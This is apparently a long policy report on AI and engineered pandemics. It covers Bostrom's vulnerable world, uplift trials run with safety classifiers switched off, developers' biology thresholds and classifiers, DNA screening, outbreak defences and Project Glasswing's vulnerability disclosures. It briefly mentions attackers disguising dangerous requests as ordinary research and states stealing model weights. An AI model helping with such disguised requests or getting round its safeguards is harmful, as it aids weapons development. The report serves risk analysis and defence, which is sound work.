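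The choice between prevention and response usually depends on whether a response exists that can be started sooner. If infections double every four days, 100 infections become more than 3 million in two months. Responding twelve days sooner would reduce that to about 400,000, which is far fewer but still a disaster. A response prepared for familiar diseases may not work against an engineered pathogen, and Hendrycks and colleagues point out in their case for nonproliferation that many viruses have no cure.

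Prevention is therefore a better investment than mitigation when few groups are capable of an attack, each is unlikely to succeed, and nobody could stop the outbreak within its first few doublings. All three conditions probably hold today for the worst pathogens. Mitigation would be the better investment if the capability spread to hundreds of groups, or if health agencies learned to contain an unfamiliar disease within weeks.

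### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has taken the case for prevention further than almost anyone. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been beneficial, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of humanity, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.

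The danger comes from a technology combined with what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate. Human motives also vary so much that a few people, whom he calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Two of Bostrom's scenarios differ only in whether the harm spreads. In the first, five semi-skilled people working for a year can build one bulky nuclear device with a yield of a few kilotons. Terrorism would become much worse, but most cities would probably survive. In the second, the same team can use that year to make a biological agent that kills billions after a single release. In that case, he expects civilisation to be destroyed within a few years, because only one group has to succeed. He notes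 that Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons.

However, he estimates that halving the number of would-be attackers, the "apocalyptic residual", would cut the risk by only 5 to 10 percent. Nobody knows how many willing attackers it would take to cause a catastrophe with a future technology. It could be one or thousands. Halving the residual helps only if the required number lies between the new total and the old one. A factor of two is about 0.3 of an order of magnitude, so if the required number is equally likely to fall anywhere within a range of three to six orders of magnitude, the chance that halving helps is 10 to 5 percent.

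Bostrom regards secrecy as a stopgap, since other scientists will rediscover what one group suppresses. Restricting materials and equipment works well against some threats, but fails when the ingredients are widely available. He sees more promise in screening the people who can use a dangerous technology in its early years, when they are all specialists in certain laboratories. This could lower the risk noticeably and leave time to prepare other defences. He also recommends slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones, a principle he calls differential technological development.

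None of this would be a general solution, which Bostrom thinks would require states to be able to intercept anyone who begins preparing an act of mass destruction. He illustrates this with a society in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and software monitors the recordings. He calculates that this would cost about $140 per person a year, or less than 1 percent of world output. He does not advocate building such a system, leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, and says almost nothing about how governments might abuse such powers.

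The economist Robin Hanson criticises that omission in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), his reply to an earlier version of Bostrom's paper. He also doubts that technology has been making the world more vulnerable in the way the nuclear scenario suggests, and warns against relying too heavily on governance to fix it. The warning is reasonable, because a government able to watch everyone could do harm on the scale Bostrom fears. His doubt about the trend is harder to assess. A long record without a black ball is reassuring if the dangers change slowly, but much less so if a new tool changes who can do advanced biology.

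Bostrom's biological scenario also assumes that mitigation would fail, because he stipulates that a single release of the agent is enough to kill billions, whatever detection, protective equipment or vaccines are in place. Elsewhere he accepts that a vulnerability closes once society can affordably keep the damage to an acceptable level. The scenario shows that contagion can make prevention indispensable if no defence works, but whether a defence would work depends on the particular pathogen and the preparations made against it.

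### What AI adds in the laboratory

AI could raise both numbers in the formula, by bringing in people who would not otherwise have tried and by improving each group's chance of success. Uplift is the increase in an attacker's chance of success, or the reduction in effort, from using an AI system. Much of the evidence for uplift comes from written tests, in which the best models now outscore specialists, but answering questions about virology is a different skill from handling cells without contaminating them.

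Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial in a real laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together model how a biologist produces a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they used doesn't cause disease. Half had only the internet, while the other half also had the leading language models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had submitted them.

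The main measure was whether participants completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The difference could easily be due to chance.

So few people finished that this result rules out very little. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming completion rates of 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it, and the experts and experienced forecasters they surveyed predicted 12 and 27 percent. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

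Other measures suggest a modest benefit. In the task of growing cells, 69 percent succeeded with AI and 55 percent without, a difference just short of statistical significance, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. That group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Pooling all the tasks gave an estimated improvement of about 1.4-fold on a typical task, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 (which would mean AI hurt) to 2.62. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned one.

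The participants' behaviour helps explain why the models' high test scores did not carry over to laboratory work. The models often gave wrong answers in one of the core tasks, and novices would have struggled to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because laboratory technique is easier to copy from a video than from text. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Over the eight weeks, the AI group became less confident in the models, while the internet group became more confident that the models would have helped.

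Some features of the trial would lead it to overstate the danger. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and nobody had to combine the tasks into one project. Other features would lead it to understate the danger, since the participants had only four hours of training with AI and newer models make fewer mistakes. Hong and colleagues say their results should not be used as an estimate of the worst case. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, was one of the two funders with a seat on the advisory board, though the funders had no authority over the design.

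In the same pooled analysis, the estimated improvement for the three core tasks together was about 1.3-fold, again with a range that includes no effect. If that applied to real attempts, which nobody has shown, the chance that at least one of 20 groups succeeds would rise from 18 to 23 percent, assuming each group had a 1 percent chance without AI. If AI also doubled the number of groups that tried, the chance would be 41 percent. A trial with volunteers can't measure how many people AI would encourage to try, although that may matter more than how much it helps each of them.

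No comparable laboratory trial using 2026 models appears to have been published by early October of that year. The newer evidence consists mostly of exercises on paper. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two versions of one model, describes an exercise in which six biologists were each paired with an expert in using language models. Each pair had 16 hours to design a defence for rice against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Three of the biologists were specialists in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams. Expert graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

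Anthropic concludes that the model cancelled out the specialists' advantage. But only six teams took part, and all of them used the model, so nobody knows how large that advantage would have been on this task without it. In another trial, five three-person teams used the model to plan a hypothetical biological attack. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic could not test any of the model's biological designs in a laboratory before the launch. It says that performance tends to be worse in practice than in tests, which agrees with Hong and colleagues' findings.

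### The developers' thresholds

AI companies have to decide what to release before such questions are settled, and they use capability thresholds to do so. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates a model "High" in biology and chemistry if, compared with the tools of 2021, it could meaningfully help novices (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) create known threats. OpenAI commits not to release such a model without safeguards that it judges sufficient. It first applied such safeguards in July 2025, to ChatGPT agent, as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had reached the High threshold. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models that year because they could not rule out meaningful help to novices.

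Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use existing weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. A model reaches CB-2 if a well-resourced team could use it in place of the few world-leading specialists whose scarcity is now the main barrier to developing new weapons of this kind.

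A CB-1 model mainly increases the number of capable attackers, which matters most while there are few of them. A CB-2 model could also increase the damage from each successful attack, because doctors may have no test or vaccine for a new pathogen and the population may have no immunity to it. Both thresholds group chemical and biological weapons together, although the case for prevention is much stronger for a contagious disease than for a poison.

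In June 2026 Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, though it was not fully confident that the model had them. On a virology test that includes images, the model scored 0.56, while experts averaged 0.22. Anthropic judged that the model fell short of CB-2 but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. Reviewers found that the model seldom produced truly new ideas and sometimes carried out plans after noticing flaws in them. Even so, Anthropic thought the model could probably speed up a well-resourced expert team working on a new biological weapon and materially raise the team's chances of success. In September Anthropic reached the same conclusions about CB-1 and CB-2 for the successor, Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty about CB-2, and kept the same biological safeguards.

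The verdicts depend on where the company draws the lines. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8* (2026), a commentary on an earlier model's system card, objects that Anthropic had recently redrawn CB-2. A model used to meet the threshold if it significantly helped those developing new weapons. It now has to be able to replace scarce experts, which Mowshowitz calls a strictly harder test. His objection is strong, since what Anthropic itself describes Mythos 5 doing sounds like significant help. The change affected the safeguards less than it might have, because Anthropic added restrictions on advanced biology to the public version without declaring that the model had crossed the threshold.

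### The restrictions and what they cost biologists

Besides training a model to refuse and vetting its users, developers can filter texts about dangerous pathogens out of its training data. Filtering is the only restriction that remains after a model's weights are public, though a user may be able to supply the missing text. Once a model is in use, separate AI systems called classifiers can check requests and answers and block those that look dangerous.

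For a CB-1 model, Anthropic uses real-time classifiers, controls on who is exempt from them, rewards for reporting ways around them, and security against theft of the model's weights. Until 2026 its classifiers blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. When it released Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, Anthropic was no longer certain that this was enough. It was concerned that well-resourced attackers might seek help with risky research that never mentions a weapon, and models had become better at practical scientific work. It therefore blocked Fable 5 from answering most questions about biology and chemistry and passed them to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

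Fewer than 5 percent of all sessions triggered any of the new classifiers, including those for hacking. That average understates the effect on people who work in biology, because nearly every biology question went to a weaker model at first. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), found the range of blocked questions at times comical. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), a new classifier in August cut these diversions by about 85 percent in the company's tests. Students and doctors benefited most. Questions in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, and Anthropic said that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

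Useful and harmful research are hard to separate because they often involve the same work. Scientists who make live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on a snake venom that makes blood pressure collapse. Anthropic adds that skilled attackers know this and present dangerous tasks as ordinary research.

Researchers' losses from the blocks are hard to measure, and the best figures come from Anthropic, which sells the model. It says that Mythos 5 made parts of drug design about ten times faster for its own protein designers, and that 9 of the 14 protein targets in one study yielded strong candidates. These candidates still need testing, so they are little help in estimating how many medicines the blocks will delay. But the blocked subjects include those that developers of vaccines and antiviral drugs need most,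 so restricting them may weaken the defences needed if prevention fails.

Vetted access is meant to reduce this burden. Anthropic planned to admit a small number of biomedical researchers at first, and by August it had a Life Sciences Verification Program that offers professionals its models with more permissive biology safeguards. Established laboratories can probably prove who they are more easily than students, small companies or researchers in countries the company knows less well. Vetting also cannot exclude every dangerous person. The FBI concluded that the 2001 anthrax letters came from a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory, who would have had excellent credentials.

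These restrictions work best against people without training, money or state backing. Anthropic believes a highly sophisticated state making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological capabilities without the safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. It rates the overall risk of a catastrophe from a new weapon as low, but higher than for any of its earlier models. A state with its own weapons programme already has specialists and laboratories, so AI may improve its chances less than those of a small group with neither.

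## Defences against an engineered outbreak: screening, detection, protective equipment and vaccines

A small group planning an attack with good advice from an AI model still has to obtain genetic material, usually from a company that makes it to order. Checks at that company can stop the attack before it infects anyone. If the group releases a pathogen, laboratories have to detect the outbreak, masks and clean air can slow it, and vaccines and drugs arrive last.

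### Screening DNA orders and customers

Biologists usually order long stretches of DNA from a supplier, which makes the molecule from a sequence they send. Before making it, the supplier uses software to compare the sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If the software finds a match, staff investigate the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to fill the order, as Gammack explains in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. Gammack, whose company sells synthetic DNA, says screening is expensive to run, delays some orders and occasionally means turning away a sale.

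Most suppliers that screen orders have done so voluntarily. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the practice to 2002, when scientists chemically synthesised poliovirus. Private developers wrote the first screening software a few years later. Gammack calls screening largely an honour system, in which a company that skips the checks may win the order.

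Screening that compares sequences with known threats works less well when a sequence looks unfamiliar. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) showed that open-source AI design software could produce altered versions of dangerous proteins that existing screening tools did not reliably detect. The researchers then developed and deployed fixes, and news reports said the updated tools caught about 97 percent of the versions most likely to work. The researchers estimated that likelihood by computer and did not make the proteins, so the real danger from the remaining 3 percent is unknown. The fix is still encouraging because it shows that suppliers can update screening tools after a weakness is found.

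American rules have been moving in the same direction. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) describes a federal standard, due to apply from 13 October 2026, under which suppliers judge a sequence by what it does rather than by its resemblance to something on a list. By 2 October the government had not issued the guidance it had promised suppliers, and a month later it replaced the whole framework.

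That framework dated from April 2024. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from the US health department's preparedness office, describes it as a condition of federal funding for life-science research. Its replacement, issued on 5 November 2026, keeps this approach and adds penalties. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, laboratories with federal money will have to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must do the following:

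- screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA, with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified;
- check who their customers are and report flagged orders;
- keep records for at least eight years.

The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that print DNA inside a laboratory. They must not run any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

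The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals. The Nuclear Threat Initiative points out that suppliers with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening, and that a future administration could revise the policy. NIST's part also depends on funding. Congress could extend the duty to everyone. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), introduced in January, would direct the Commerce Department to write binding rules. A House bill of 31 August, listed in Policy Soup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026), is also in committee. In June, researchers and former White House officials called for mandatory screening in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). Major suppliers support legislation for the whole US market. The Nuclear Threat Initiative hopes that the next Congress, which meets in January 2027, will pass a combined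 bill.

The British government published screening guidance in October 2024, but it creates no legal duty. The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025, and its new biosecurity safeguards include screening by DNA suppliers, according to Mondaq's *Bridging The Gap*. The act was not yet law in October 2026, when an Austrian parliamentary committee was still debating it (OTS, *EU-Ausschuss des Bundesrats*, 2026). *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt American standards anyway to keep American customers.

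How much protection screening provides depends on the suppliers that do it worst. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out 2030 targets for Sentinel Bio, a funder of biosecurity work. The targets are for more than 80 percent of companies to screen both orders and customers, and for 90 percent of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80 percent of suppliers screened and caught nine in ten dangerous orders, an attacker who chose a supplier at random would have a 72 percent chance of being stopped. An attacker who knew which companies did not screen could simply order from one of them, so the targets also include keeping that information uncertain.

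Monrad and colleagues also acknowledge that technical advances, including AI agents, could make screening less robust than they had hoped. They are responding with better software, controls on other biological supplies and services, and ways to pass warnings to the police. As far as they can tell, nobody works full-time on securing benchtop machines.

### Finding an outbreak early

Doctors usually test for the diseases they suspect, so an unfamiliar pathogen can produce a series of negative results. Metagenomic sequencing avoids this problem by reading fragments of all the genetic material in a sample. Software then looks for fragments that resemble a known threat, show signs of engineering or quickly become more common from week to week.

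Wastewater sampling can cover a whole city without anyone visiting a doctor, but the pathogen is heavily diluted. Suppose that when 1 percent of a city catches a new virus in a week, one in ten million genetic fragments in the wastewater comes from that virus. Reading a billion fragments would then turn up about 100 from the virus, but only about one if 0.01 percent had caught it. Finding 100 at that earlier stage would take roughly a hundred times as much sequencing, but if infections double every four days, it would give almost four more weeks to respond. Swabs from hospital patients contain far more of the pathogen, but they miss people who aren't yet ill enough to seek care.

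Most of the evidence that surveillance can give useful warning comes from viruses that laboratories already knew to look for. British health officials found poliovirus in London's sewage in 2022 and offered young children extra vaccine doses before any case of paralysis appeared. An American programme that tests arriving air travellers detected one variant of the Covid-19 virus 43 days before anyone else in the country reported it.

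Covid-19 showed that sharing a virus's genome can take longer than sequencing it. By 27 December 2019, a commercial laboratory in China had read most of the new virus's genome from a patient's sample. Chinese authorities announced a cluster of pneumonia cases four days later, and scientists published the genome on 11 January. An outbreak that doubles every four days would grow about thirteenfold in the 15 days between the laboratory's finding and publication. Better sequencing alone would not have shortened that delay, because somebody also had to be willing to publish the result.

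The main American wastewater programme has cost about $125 million a year, or less than 40 cents per person. Most of that pays for tests that target known pathogens. Detecting an unknown one early would take more sequencing, as well as people with the authority to act on an ambiguous signal.

### Respirators, ventilation and germicidal light

Masks and clean air can work against an airborne pathogen that nobody has identified. How much protection a population needs depends on the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of people each infected person infects. An outbreak shrinks, and transmission eventually ends, when

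**R × (1 − reduction) < 1**

If R, the average number of people each infected person infects, is 3, the measures together must prevent more than two-thirds of transmission for the outbreak to shrink. A respirator is a mask that seals against the face and filters the air. An N95, the most common American type, must stop at least 95 percent of test particles, but leaks around the edges make it less effective in use.

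The table shows how many people would have to wear respirators when R is 3. It assumes that the same people wear them at every contact and mix evenly with everyone else. The last column also assumes that respirators filter outgoing breath as effectively as incoming air, so if a share u of people wear respirators with effectiveness e, the reduction is u × (1 − (1 − e)²).

| Effectiveness in use | Share of people needed if it protects only the wearer | Share needed if it also protects others |
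|---|---|---|
| 50% | cannot end transmission alone | more than 89% |
| 70% | more than 95% | more than 73% |
| 80% | more than 83% | more than 69% |
| 95% | more than 70% | more than 67% |

Once respirators are fairly good, improving them further helps less and less, because the people who don't wear them keep infecting one another. In this example, at least two-thirds of people would have to wear a respirator, however good it was.

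People also take respirators off at home. If 30 percent of transmission happens there, home contacts alone account for an R of 0.9, and transmission everywhere else would have to fall by more than 95 percent to bring the total below 1. Respirators are therefore more promising for keeping hospitals, food supplies and power stations running than for ending an outbreak by themselves.

Masks can protect a population much less than their filtration in the laboratory would suggest. In a trial covering about 340,000 adults in rural Bangladesh, researchers gave out cloth and surgical masks and promoted their use in some villages, and used other villages for comparison. Proper mask-wearing rose from 13 to 42 percent, and symptomatic infections confirmed by blood tests fell by about 9 percent. The trial is weak evidence of what near-universal use of good respirators could achieve, because these masks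 leaked much more than respirators and most people still did not wear them properly. It does show that near-universal use is hard to reach, even when masks are free and actively promoted.

Protective equipment has to be stockpiled before an outbreak. The US distributed about 85 million N95 respirators from its national stockpile during the 2009 flu pandemic and did not replace most of them. In early 2020 the stockpile held about 12 million, while officials estimated that a severe pandemic might require 3.5 billion. Britain had planned for influenza and ran short of gowns and other equipment. Its National Audit Office found that between February and July 2020 the government paid £12.5 billion for protective equipment that would have cost £2.5 billion at 2019 prices. Reusable rubber respirators would make a stockpile cheaper to maintain. At roughly $30 each, enough for 50 million essential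 workers would cost $1.5 billion, plus replacement filters.

Ventilation, filters and germicidal ultraviolet light protect people without requiring them to do anything. Conventional germicidal lamps shine across a room above people's heads and inactivate microbes as the air circulates. In a hospital in Lima, researchers piped air from a tuberculosis ward to guinea pigs. About 10 percent of the animals became infected when the lamps were used, compared with 35 percent without them. Newer lamps use a shorter wavelength, called far-UVC, which barely penetrates skin, so they could shine directly into an occupied room. In a room-sized test chamber, far-UVC lamps removed 98 percent of airborne bacteria within minutes.

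Results are weaker in buildings where people come and go. A trial of germicidal light in Australian care homes, published in 2025, found a reduction in respiratory infections, but on the trial's main measure the reduction could have been due to chance. The lamps were in common areas, and residents could still infect one another in their bedrooms or at close range.

Air cleaning is more valuable when combined with other measures, because each measure reduces the transmission that the others leave. If air cleaning cut overall transmission by 40 percent, an R of 3 would fall to 1.8. Respirators that are 80 percent effective in both directions would then bring R down to 1 if about 46 percent of people wore them, compared with 69 percent without air cleaning. A 40 percent cut would require installing equipment across much of a country's indoor space, which takes years, but once installed it works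 from the first day of an outbreak.

### Vaccines and drugs

The newest vaccines use messenger RNA, a molecule that carries instructions for cells to make a harmless piece of a virus, which the immune system learns to recognise. To target a new virus, manufacturers mainly change the RNA sequence and keep the rest of the product and the production process. Scientists designed a leading Covid-19 vaccine within days, but testing and manufacturing it took much longer.

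| Date | Days since the genome was published | Event | Reported deaths worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 January 2020 | 0 | scientists publish the virus's genome | 1 |
| 16 March | 65 | first volunteer receives a vaccine | about 7,000 |
| 20 April | 100 | | about 170,000 |
| 27 July | 198 | final-stage trials of two RNA vaccines begin | about 650,000 |
| 9 November | 303 | Pfizer and BioNTech announce that theirs works | about 1.3 million |
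| 2 December | 326 | Britain authorises it | about 1.5 million |

China and Russia had authorised vaccines earlier, but without results from a large trial. By 2 December countries had reported about 64 million infections. The true number was far higher, since the World Health Organization (WHO) had estimated in October that about one in ten people worldwide, or more than 750 million, might already have caught the virus.

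The first COVID-19 vaccine took 326 days to develop, a record; the previous fastest, for mumps, had taken about four years. Researchers had worked on related coronaviruses for years and already knew which viral protein to target. The US government paid for factories and doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, and trials produced results quickly because infections were so common. With a different pathogen, developers might have none of these advantages, and there is still no HIV vaccine after four decades of research.

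In 2021 the G7 countries backed the 100 Days Mission, which aims to have safe and effective vaccines, tests and treatments ready within 100 days of recognising a pandemic threat. Meeting the vaccine target depends on work done in advance. Researchers develop and test prototype vaccines for each family of viruses likely to cause a pandemic, then adapt the closest prototype when a new member of the family appears. Manufacturers keep production capacity ready, and regulators agree beforehand on what evidence they will accept.

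Pfizer's final Covid-19 vaccine trial alone took 105 days to produce its first results, longer than the entire 100-day target. To meet the target, regulators would have to authorise a vaccine based on earlier trials of its prototype and on measured immune responses, and check its effectiveness while people were already receiving it. Researchers at Imperial College London estimated in 2024 that Covid-19 vaccines delivered on the 100-day schedule would have prevented a further 8.3 million deaths.

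Progress since 2021 has been fastest where a candidate vaccine already existed. Health workers in Rwanda started giving an experimental vaccine nine days after the country reported an outbreak of Marburg virus in September 2024. Uganda began a vaccine trial four days after declaring an outbreak of Sudan virus, a relative of Ebola, in January 2025. Both responses used doses from earlier research, and neither outbreak was large enough to show how well the vaccines worked. No vaccine for a newly discovered virus appears to have been authorised within 100 days of sequencing the virus's genome.

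A finished vaccine can also sit unused. Regulators had approved a vaccine for mpox in 2019, but the Democratic Republic of Congo began vaccinating only in October 2024, seven weeks after the WHO declared an international emergency. Covid-19 vaccines were also unevenly distributed, and at the end of 2021 fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. The 100 Days Mission's target is for the time to a usable product, so some countries could wait much longer for doses even if the mission succeeded.

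Existing drugs are the quickest treatments to deploy if they turn out to work. In June 2020, a British trial showed that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among Covid-19 patients on ventilators by about a third, though it did not stop transmission. Buying drugs before an outbreak is risky because there may be no patients to test them on when regulators assess them. The United States approved and stockpiled tecovirimat against smallpox on the basis of animal studies and safety tests in healthy volunteers. When researchers later tried it against mpox, a related disease, it did not heal patients' lesions faster than a placebo. It might work better against smallpox, but testing that in people would be unethical.

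### Who is paying

The US government has recently cut funding for some of the defences that matter most for a fast response to an outbreak. In May 2025 the health department cancelled a $590 million award to Moderna for pandemic flu vaccines. In August it began winding down 22 messenger-RNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million, arguing that such vaccines protect poorly against respiratory infections. Many vaccine researchers disputed this. The cuts affected the technology that had produced the fastest Covid-19 vaccines. The administration's 2026 budget proposal would also have cut the national wastewater monitoring programme from $125 million to $25 million.

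Other funders have replaced only part of this money. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international fund that leads much of the vaccine work for the 100 Days Mission, offered Moderna up to $54 million in December 2025 to continue with a pandemic flu vaccine. CEPI had sought $3.5 billion for the five years from 2022 but secured about $1.5 billion at its fundraising summit that year, including $150 million each from the Gates Foundation and Wellcome, a British medical charity.

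AI developers have also started to fund biodefence. OpenAI led a $15 million investment in Red Queen Bio, a biodefence company, in November 2025, and its start-up fund joined a $30 million funding round for another, Valthos. OpenAI's foundation has announced a $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and to AI resilience in general, but did not specify a share for biodefence. For comparison, an expert panel advising the G20 countries estimated in 2021 that the world needed an extra $15 billion a year in international funding to prepare for pandemics.

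Even the larger sum looks cheap next to the damage from a pandemic. The International Monetary Fund estimated the lost output from Covid-19 at about $13.8 trillion through 2024. If a pandemic that costly comes once a century, the average loss is $138 billion a year, not counting the deaths. Spending $15 billion a year would pay for itself if it prevented 11 percent of that loss.

### Whether the defences would work against an attack

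Nobody has tested these defences against the deliberate release of a contagious engineered pathogen. An attacker might choose an agent because existing vaccines and drugs do not work against it. A release could also start with more infections than a natural outbreak, which usually begins with a few people. If infections double every four days, starting with sixteen times as many would put the outbreak four doublings ahead and cancel out sixteen days of earlier warning.

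National preparedness scores are a poor substitute for such a test. In *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) propose measuring a country's readiness for AI-related attacks with indicators such as emergency plans, medical stockpiles and DNA screening. In a trial on Australia, they found possible gaps in stockpiling and screening, but had no agreed level of readiness to compare the country with. For biological risks they drew on the Global Health Security Index, which ranked the United States first for preparedness in 2019. The country went on to have one of the highest Covid-19 death tolls. A later analysis that adjusted for countries' age structures and unreported deaths found that high-scoring countries did tend to do better, although the United States was an exception. Plans and equipment therefore seem to help, but a government may still use them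 badly.

Supporters reply that most of these defences also work against natural outbreaks. Sequencing, respirators, clean air and vaccines would be worth buying even if no terrorist ever released a pathogen, and engineers and health officials learn from each natural outbreak what fails. This is a good answer to the charge that the money might be wasted, but a weaker argument for relying on these defences instead of restricting AI models, because an attacker, unlike nature, could design a pathogen to evade the medicines a country has.

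The reply also doesn't apply to DNA screening, which does nothing against a virus that jumps from animals to people. The case for screening depends on the risk of deliberate misuse and laboratory accidents, and there is no count of the attacks it has prevented. But screening costs little compared with a pandemic, and unlike the later defences it can prevent the first infection.

Of the defences that act after a release, respirators and clean air depend least on predicting which pathogen will be used. Changing a virus's proteins may defeat a vaccine, but a filter removes the particles that carry the virus whatever its genes. Respirators and clean air don't help against diseases that spread by touch or through food, and some rich countries ran short of respirators during Covid-19. Governments that want this protection have to buy it before an outbreak, when the expense is harder to justify.

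## Project Glasswing: holding back a model while defenders patch

A good software patch removes a flaw completely, and automatic updates can install it on millions of machines within days. If defenders could find the flaws first, even a short restriction on attackers' tools might be enough. Anthropic tested this idea in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws. It withheld the model from the public and gave it to selected defenders.

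*Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's launch announcement of 7 April, named eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

Anthropic expected other developers to match Mythos Preview soon, and some of them might not be careful about who used their models. Anthropic also had no reliable way to stop its own customers from misusing the model. It did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but hoped to release models of similar ability once it could block their most dangerous uses.

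The announcement described three of the model's discoveries. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was a flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user account into full control of the machine. Maintainers had patched all of these before Anthropic described them.

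### From a candidate to an installed patch

Anthropic also ran the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anyone can read and reuse their code, and volunteers maintain many of them. The model first produces a candidate, which is a crash or suspected flaw that nobody has checked. In a step called triage, one of six outside security firms then tries to reproduce the problem and judges how serious it is. If the flaw is real and has no fix yet, the project's maintainers receive a detailed report.

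Under coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a flaw tells the maintainer privately and publishes the details only after a fix or a deadline. In a progress report of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic gives the usual deadline as 90 days after discovery. If a patch comes sooner, the finder publishes the details about 45 days after the patch, so that users have time to install it.

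Some reports skip triage. Certain maintainers asked for everything the model found, checked or not, and Anthropic sends them the raw findings.

A maintainer then has to understand the flaw, write a fix, test it and release it. Anthropic says this takes two weeks on average for a serious flaw, though that figure presumably covers only flaws that maintainers have already fixed.

The released patch still has to reach the machines that run the software. Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* reports on a study of this stage by the security company Tuskira. Other projects copy open-source code into their own products, so one flaw in the image software ImageMagick can affect 18 or more packages that each need an update. Companies then spend two to six weeks testing an ordinary patch, because a stricter check on inputs may reject data that used to work. Tuskira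 estimates that three to five months pass between the private report and an installed fix.

A company can shorten the dangerous part of that delay by working out which machines are exposed. In Tuskira's example, a serious flaw in the web server nginx seems to threaten 1,200 machines. Only three use the vulnerable feature, accept connections from strangers and also lack a firewall that would block the attack. Those three need a patch immediately, and the others can wait until the patch has been tested.

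### The backlog

Anthropic publishes running totals on a dashboard. The headline figures for 22 May were 1,596 reported flaws in 281 projects, and maintainers had patched 97 of the flaws. Coopersmith (2026) copied these figures to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The other May figures below come from Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* (2026). The November figures come from the dashboard itself (Anthropic, 2026) and include flaws found by other Claude models.

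| Stage | 22 May | 2 November | Average increase per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 | 91 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 | 27 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 | 26 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | 21 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 | 13 |
| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 | 3 |

By November, 4,458 reports had no known patch, and the backlog was growing by about 18 reports a day. At the average pace since May, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear it, even if Anthropic sent no more reports.

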